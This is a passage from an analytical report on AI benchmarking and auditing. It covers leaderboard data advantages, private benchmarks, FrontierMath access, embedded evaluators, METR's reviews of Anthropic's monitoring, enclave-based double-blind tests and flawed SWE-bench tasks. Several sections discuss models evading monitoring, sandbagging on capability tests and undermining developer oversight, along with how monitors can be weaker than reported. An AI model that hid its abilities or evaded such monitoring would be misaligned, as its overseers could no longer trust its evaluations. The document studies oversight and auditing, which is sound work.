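Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that serves its model from its own computers receives every prompt that Arena sends to the model. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers often have to use public data or ask Arena for 20 percent of the data from their battles. Arena also shows some models more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with at most 3.3 percent for a model from the startup Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

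Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent. Arena disputed their figure of just under 9 percent for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones. Their estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6 percent.

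Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9 percent counting close paraphrases. Since most did not reappear, a developer would probably gain more from learning what Arena's users tend to ask and which answers they like than from the repeated prompts.

To estimate that gain, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each on a different amount of data from Arena battles. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

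| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112 percent is the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. On Arena's scale this would be worth about 200 points, far more than a developer could get by picking the luckiest of 27 equal variants. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result doesn't carry over to live voting. The objection is fair about the size of the gain, but ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena, and the experiment shows that Arena's data can help a lot with that kind of prompt.

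It is less clear that the gain comes from gaming the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as evidence that the model did not improve more generally. But MMLU is multiple-choice, and a model could become much better at helping people with open-ended requests without improving on it. Conversations from a different site would have been a better check.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

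Unlike Arena, whose prompts change constantly, most benchmarks are fixed, and their owners often hope that hiding the items will keep the benchmarks useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this idea by examining which of 60 text benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that they could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

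Their index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by an estimate of its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n ),

where n is the number of test items. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are almost tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth best 98.2. R is about 0.30 and the index 0.92, which counts as very high saturation.

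The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. With n, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which counts as low. Switching to n left the order of the 60 benchmarks much the same, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category out of the study's five. The finding that 29 of the 60 are highly saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of √n, while comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

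Akhtar and colleagues classed 56 of the benchmarks as public and 4 as private, and found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation between the two groups. They then used a Bayesian regression to estimate simultaneously the effects of each benchmark's age, size, popularity, language coverage, answer format, method of construction, and public or private status. Age and size had the most consistent effects, and privacy had no reliable effect. Part of the effect of size is built into the index, because a larger n shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index for any given gap.

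They conclude that evaluators should not rely on hidden test sets alone to prevent saturation. But with only four private benchmarks, the study could hardly have found a benefit. Suppose none of the four had been among the 29 highly saturated ones. If we picked four of the 60 benchmarks at random, the chance of missing all 29 would be

(31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ≈ 6.5 percent.

Even a perfect record for the private benchmarks would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The regression cannot fix this, because it uses the same four cases and also has to separate the effect of privacy from the effects of age and difficulty.

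Saturation is also a poor measure of contamination. If the five best models all solve 98 percent of a hidden test, the index will be close to 1 even if none of them has seen the items before. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can mean that models have mastered a task. Contamination can even lower the index. If only one developer's model has memorised the items, its score will be well above the others' and the benchmark will appear to separate the best models well. The study therefore provides no evidence that hidden sets fail to prevent memorisation.

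### Evaluators who sell training data

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that the owner of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring. They show how the choice of items can decide the result. Suppose two models each solve half of all possible tasks. If the evaluator keeps only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first looks far better, even though every item is sound and nothing has leaked. Readers can check the items for such a pattern only if the test is public.

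Evaluators that also sell training data have a financial reason to favour their customers' models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point out that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on SEAL. Such a company could design its test around its customers' strengths. Bansal and Maini were more interested in whether having the same experts write the training data and judge the answers could cause bias even when everyone acts in good faith.

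The researchers simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o as the experts at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the other. The two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. Both judges then compared the two copies' responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval.

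| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

When the researchers converted these results to ratings, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points with GPT-4o as the judge and trailed by 81 with Claude as the judge. Whether a customer saw a close contest or a clear winner would depend on which company ran the leaderboard.

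Bansal and Maini report a "self-bias" of 12.9 percent for GPT-4o and 10.5 percent for Claude. Both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes between the judges, so they are not separate findings. The experiment can't show how much of that difference is due to each judge. If Claude's answers made better training data, GPT-4o may have been unfair to the copy trained on them, and Claude may have judged accurately. If the two sets of answers were equally good, nearly all the bias was Claude's.

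The experiment also replaces a varied group of human experts with a single language model with one consistent style. The effect could be smaller when many people with different tastes write the data and judge the answers. Bansal and Maini note that they did not see the effect in SEAL's rankings at the time. The effect should also matter less when answers are graded against a fixed key or by software tests, although a company could still sell training data that closely resembles its hidden items.

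They recommend that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests, which would reveal nothing about the test items. They also recommend that evaluators separate the staff who produce training data from those who run tests, as banks separate staff to prevent conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues likewise argue that evaluators should be open about who defines a benchmark and how they choose its components.

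### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 percent, when earlier models had scored about 2 percent. Epoch AI disclosed the funding at about the same time, but not that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI's access became widely known in January 2025 through a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, and most reportedly did not know about OpenAI's role.

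Epoch AI explained the agreement in a statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It requested that permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically.

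OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Even if it kept the promise, it could have used the problems in other ways, such as comparing versions of a model or deciding which areas of mathematics to work on. None of this shows that OpenAI did so. OpenAI also ran the o3 test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch AI had no part in it and that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different subset of problems.

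Epoch AI's main safeguard was a *holdout*, a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI was still finalising this set when it published the statement, after OpenAI had announced o3's score. OpenAI would still get the text of these problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. The holdout in Tier 4, a later and harder set, is stricter. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and had seen neither the other 20 nor their solutions.

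With the holdouts, one can compare how OpenAI's models perform on problems whose solutions the company has and on problems whose solutions it doesn't have. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the Tier 4 result for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
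| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. The margin of error is about 15 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 25 points higher.

In Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems. Epoch AI described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", which is accurate but does not rule overfitting out. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them in the smaller, held-out group. The held-out problems are therefore probably easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the others.

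OpenAI's access is exclusive, so models from Google and Anthropic could serve as a control. If they also do about 30 points better on the held-out problems, the gap comes from a difference in difficulty. If they do 50 points better, OpenAI's models have an unexplained advantage of 20 points on the problems OpenAI can see. With only 48 problems, though, the control would detect only a large advantage.

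The restrictions on sharing also limited who could look for mistakes. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 percent of the problems had errors, and it repeated that figure in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Public benchmarks can contain just as many errors, as SWE-bench Pro did, but any developer can look for them. For most of FrontierMath, OpenAI was the only developer that could compare its models' wrong answers with the official solutions.

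## Auditors who work under confidentiality

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to share FrontierMath's problems, or even to say who had paid for them. Auditors who examine a developer's unreleased models, internal records or safety measures work under similar contracts. They may see far more than anyone else outside the company, but the developer has a say in how much they can publish.

### What the agreements cover

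A confidentiality agreement can restrict what auditors reveal about the models they tested, the documents they read, the staff they interviewed and the conclusions they reached. It can also let the developer remove passages from a report, delay it or veto it. These clauses protect different people, and most can be misused.

| Clause | Whom it mainly protects | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about unreleased models | The developer, whose rivals would like to know its plans | Hiding that a risky model is already in use inside the company |
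| Redaction of technical details | The developer; also the public, if the details would help attackers | Removing evidence that weakens the developer's case |
| Redaction of customer data | Customers | Little |
| Delay | The public, while the developer fixes a security flaw | Holding back bad news until after a release |
| Veto | The developer's reputation, since redaction can already protect secrets | Suppressing an unfavourable audit |
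| Secrecy about the auditor's own prompts | The test, which the auditor can then use again | Hiding mistakes in the test |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about a 186-page document of the same name, the company also withheld some passages to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Anthropic's models might evade monitoring more easily if they were trained on descriptions of how it works.

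Auditors have their own secrecy rules, partly because developers won't give access to people who leak. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that at the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

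### What auditors can learn at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, auditors can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With *white-box* access, they can also inspect its weights and internal activity and fine-tune it. *Outside-the-box* access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

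Suppose a model does badly on a test of hacking skills. An auditor with black-box access can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or is holding back. With white-box access, the auditor can fine-tune it on a few solved examples. If its score then rises sharply, it probably had most of the skill already. With outside-the-box access, the auditor can check whether anything in the training would have rewarded the model for holding back, and can search the training data for leaked test items.

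Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They think developers can combine technical, physical and legal safeguards to offer deeper access without much risk to their secrets.

The timing of auditors' access also matters. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo therefore wants developers to accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as an employee.

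### Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 several leading AI companies committed to something like this, though nobody had settled the details. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the number at six. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them like colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms for publication.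 Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

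OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Two of them have published their terms in some detail: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A third, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models.

| Assessor | Scope | What the developer can redact | What the assessor can publish |
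|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its own assessments, and its opinion of the redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; whether models undermine oversight in training, testing and internal use | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions | Two reports, including how redactions affect them |
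| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | Confidential information | Its findings, after any delay OpenAI requests |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

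OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. If that model turned out to deceive its users, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. OpenAI would know, and so would the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings and would be left to act on them.

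Apollo's agreement lets it publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. This prevents Apollo from presenting an employee's mistake or guess as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient remark out of the report. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

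OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI follows this rule, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding might also be confidential. The assessors' right to describe the restrictions is a stronger safeguard. Transluce, for example, will list what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, without revealing any trade secrets.

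Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Apollo's and Transluce's assessments have just begun, so it is too early to judge how heavily OpenAI will redact them.

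Funding terms also vary. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a conflict of interest similar to that of companies that both sell training data and run leaderboards.

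### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's safety claims under older terms. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models did misbehave. Those safeguards include monitoring how the models behave when staff use them.

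Anthropic gave METR the internal version of its risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

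The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the safeguards too much, even if everything in that version was true.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. To its credit, it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback. But Anthropic had already removed the examples from its own report, so a reader who knew only that the review was unredacted could have missed how much evidence was hidden.

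In its next assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had more access this time, and the assessment had far more redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

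METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is a much broader right than the one it announced in October for METR's embedded staff. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster.

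METR published an unredacted review when Anthropic had a veto, and a heavily redacted assessment when METR had extensive access. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a developer has little to remove from a report by auditors who saw little confidential evidence.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR's evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to use the models themselves. In Casper and colleagues' terms, they had outside-the-box access without black-box access. They could learn what Anthropic had measured but could not check whether the measurements were sound.

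The public version of Anthropic's report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found a factor above 2 plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

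An auditor who reads both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document can find this kind of problem without publishing secrets. METR read both kinds of drafts from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### What readers can infer from a verdict

Readers who can't see the evidence have to judge the auditor instead. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer's monitoring is weak. Also suppose that an auditor with access would detect weak monitoring 80 percent of the time and would wrongly call sound monitoring weak 10 percent of the time. The table shows what the reader should believe in several situations.

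| What the reader sees | Chance that monitoring is weak |
|---|---|
| No audit | 20% |
| A favourable review that the developer could not block | 5% |
| A favourable review from a developer that would have vetoed a bad one | 5% |
| No review, though the reader knows that this developer commissioned one | 67% |
| A favourable review from an auditor who turns half of all bad verdicts into good ones to avoid a veto | 14% |
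| One favourable review, when the developer secretly hired three independent auditors and hid any bad verdicts | 11% |

A developer's veto over publication does harm if the threat of it makes auditors soften their verdicts, or if readers don't know how many audits took place. The second problem is the same as when a developer tests 27 models and publishes only the best score. Otherwise, a favourable review is as informative as it would be without the veto, because the developer would have published it anyway.

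Auditors can help readers by announcing an assessment before it starts, as Apollo and Transluce did. Readers can then draw conclusions if no report appears. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR showed the companies a draft as a courtesy and didn't need their approval, but a company could leave the exercise without public notice. This option may make companies more willing to take part, but it prevents readers from knowing whether the companies in the final report are the ones with the least to hide.

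The 20, 80 and 10 percent are invented, and readers of a real audit have little basis for choosing such numbers. But they can trust some parts of a verdict more than others. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's monitoring are more credible because Anthropic could have vetoed them and didn't. METR's agreement that the risk was low lacks that support. It will also become less convincing as models improve, because it depends mostly on the models being too weak to do much harm. The quality of the monitoring will then matter more.

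A verdict can also show whether hidden evidence is favourable without showing how much it should change readers' estimates. Readers know that the withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, but they can't tell whether the examples would lower a sensible estimate of the share of misbehaviour it catches from 95 percent to 90 or to 50.

METR gave readers more detail in its assessment of research speed. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and added that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising. METR based the estimate partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analyzing it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR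 also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The wide range shows how much the final figure depends on judgement. According to Brinsa, the METR team was not unanimous, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to speed up. If faster competitors would make AI more dangerous, that secrecy could protect the public. It also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which redacted passages protect the public and which protect the company.

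Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to relying on auditors' opinions. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to keep them, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make the kind of structured claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Cotra also argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements, so hiding the evidence slows the research that would make later audits more reliable.

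Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators verify or refute them. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. A verdict on that claim would be easier to interpret than a general statement that risk is low, because a single well-documented case would refute the claim. But if Apollo found no such case, readers would still need to know how thoroughly it had searched.

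Readers know even less about the US government's testing. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not release information about the framework. The government has good reasons to hide the test items, and perhaps any results that describe dangerous abilities. But without the framework's terms, readers can't tell what the tests cover or what would count as failing. NIST's face recognition tests show that a government agency can publish its procedures and still keep its test data secret.

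### How a double-blind evaluation works

Confidentiality agreements depend on people keeping their promises. A *double-blind evaluation* replaces some of those promises with hardware and encryption, so the developer can't see the test items and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Trask and colleagues run the model and the test inside a secure enclave, which hides its contents from whoever operates the computer.

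The protection begins with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also generates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

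A double-blind evaluation then has four main stages:

1. *Attestation.* The chip computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each layer of software in the enclave, and signs the list. The developer and the evaluator each compare it with the fingerprints they expect. They also send the chip a new random number to include in its reply, so that nobody can pass off an old report as current.
2. *Encrypted loading.* If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts. Both travel through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
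3. *Joint approval of code.* Each side submits the code it wants to run, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
4. *Release of results.* The enclave sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on in advance, and then shuts down.

A fingerprint shows that software hasn't changed, but not what the software does. The design therefore calls for *reproducible builds*, in which the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical program with the same fingerprint. If someone substitutes a version that secretly copies the prompts, its fingerprint won't match.

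The code for running a model may contain trade secrets, which makes joint approval harder. Trask and colleagues propose that a developer black out the sensitive parts. The enclave then checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. The evaluator learns that the code can't leak the prompts, but doesn't learn how the model works. Evaluators can hide parts of their own code in the same way.

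Anthropic and the UK's AISI tried an early version in 2024. They ran GPT-2, an old model with public weights, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Since neither the model nor the data was secret, the trial could test the software but not whether two organisations would trust it with real secrets.

### The Gemini pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google announced a trial that used real secrets in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are proprietary, on prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind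 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and that the evaluators did not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the AILuminate responses themselves.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the protection. Gemini's code uses proprietary components, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions, but agreed to go ahead. The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an exact copy because each build includes a private signing key. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

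This last gap matters because Google owned the model, operated the cloud and helped verify the enclave in the pilot. An enclave protects its users on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't work together against them, so even with the encryption, AVERI had to trust the company from which it was hiding the prompts. Nothing suggests that Google abused that trust, and secretly copying the prompts would probably have been harder than saving them from an ordinary test. A test on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would come closer to removing the need to trust Google.

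The procedure as described also doesn't show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Attestation covers the software, but the weights stay hidden from the evaluator, so a developer could load a more cautious version of its model, much as Meta listed a customised Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. The developer could address this by publishing a fingerprint of the tested weights and proving that the weights in its public service match it.

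Enclaves hide test items, but they don't limit feedback from scores or stop a model from recognising a test.

The paper gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether Gemini did better or worse in the pilot than in ordinary testing. Its authors all work for organisations that took part. The model was small enough to run on one graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many machines. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at less than 5 percent and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

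The pilot shows such a test is feasible, but not how often ordinary tests leak. Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and promises not to log prompts "have long kept external test prompts confidential", which gives little reason to think leaks are common. MLCommons could check for leaks by sending a developer 1,000 reserve prompts in the ordinary way and using 1,000 similar ones only in an enclave. It could then test the developer's next model on both sets. If the model gave unsafe answers to 3 percent of the exposed prompts and 5 percent of the protected ones, the difference would be 2 ± 1.7 percentage points, just large enough to suggest a leak.

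## What outsiders can check when a test is hidden

A secure enclave can stop a developer from copying a test's items, but it can't show that the items are any good. The answer key may contain mistakes, a question may be unclear, or the grader may reject correct responses. Someone has to read the items to find such faults.

People who complain that nobody can reproduce a hidden test may mean that outsiders can't rerun it, can't repeat the study with new items, or can't check that the items and grader are correct. Outsiders would need different information for each of these tasks.

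| What outsiders want to do | What they need | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | Items, answer key, grader, exact prompts and settings, and the same version of the model | Whether the reported score is accurate |
| Repeat the study with new items | The method for finding, writing and selecting items, and some examples | Whether the result holds beyond the original items |
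| Check the items and grader | Items, answer key and grader, and preferably the models' responses | Whether correct responses earn credit |

Reruns can produce different scores even when everything is public. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores on the 484 that work on Epoch's computers. A model that solves 80 percent of those could score between 77.4 and 80.6 percent on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 16. On Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI warns that a different judging model or prompt can change how borderline answers are graded, and asks evaluators to document both. An exact rerun can't reveal a wrong answer key, because it produces the same wrong score.

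The teams that made new versions of ImageNet and GSM8K followed the original methods and used the original items to match the difficulty. Outsiders could make a new version of a hidden test in a similar way if its owner published the method and some examples, but matching the difficulty would be harder.

### OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 from 1,699 tasks in the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each task, partly to see whether its software tests might reject a correct solution, and OpenAI kept 500.

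By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three. The remaining 7 had other faults.

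OpenAI looked where faults were most likely, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500, and the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the other 362. The method also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate project, SWE-ABS, that wrote stricter tests and ran them on solutions from the top 30 entries. The stricter tests rejected about 20 percent of the solutions that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 entries changed rank.

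OpenAI's review also looked for contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points of its score. In one, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added a setting of that name around that time.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from three companies for what they had memorized about every task. It gave GPT-5 the solutions and 15 turns to find a prompt that would make a model reveal this information. A second model rated how much each answer revealed, and another check ruled out cases in which GPT-5 had disclosed too much in its prompts. OpenAI published one example for each model.

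| Model | What the published prompt contained | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Task number and part of the description | The exact fix, including a condition the prompt didn't mention |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Task number and the subject of the bug | The file, the function and a programmer's comment, word for word |
| Google's Gemini 3 Flash | Task number only | Details of the description and the fix, word for word |

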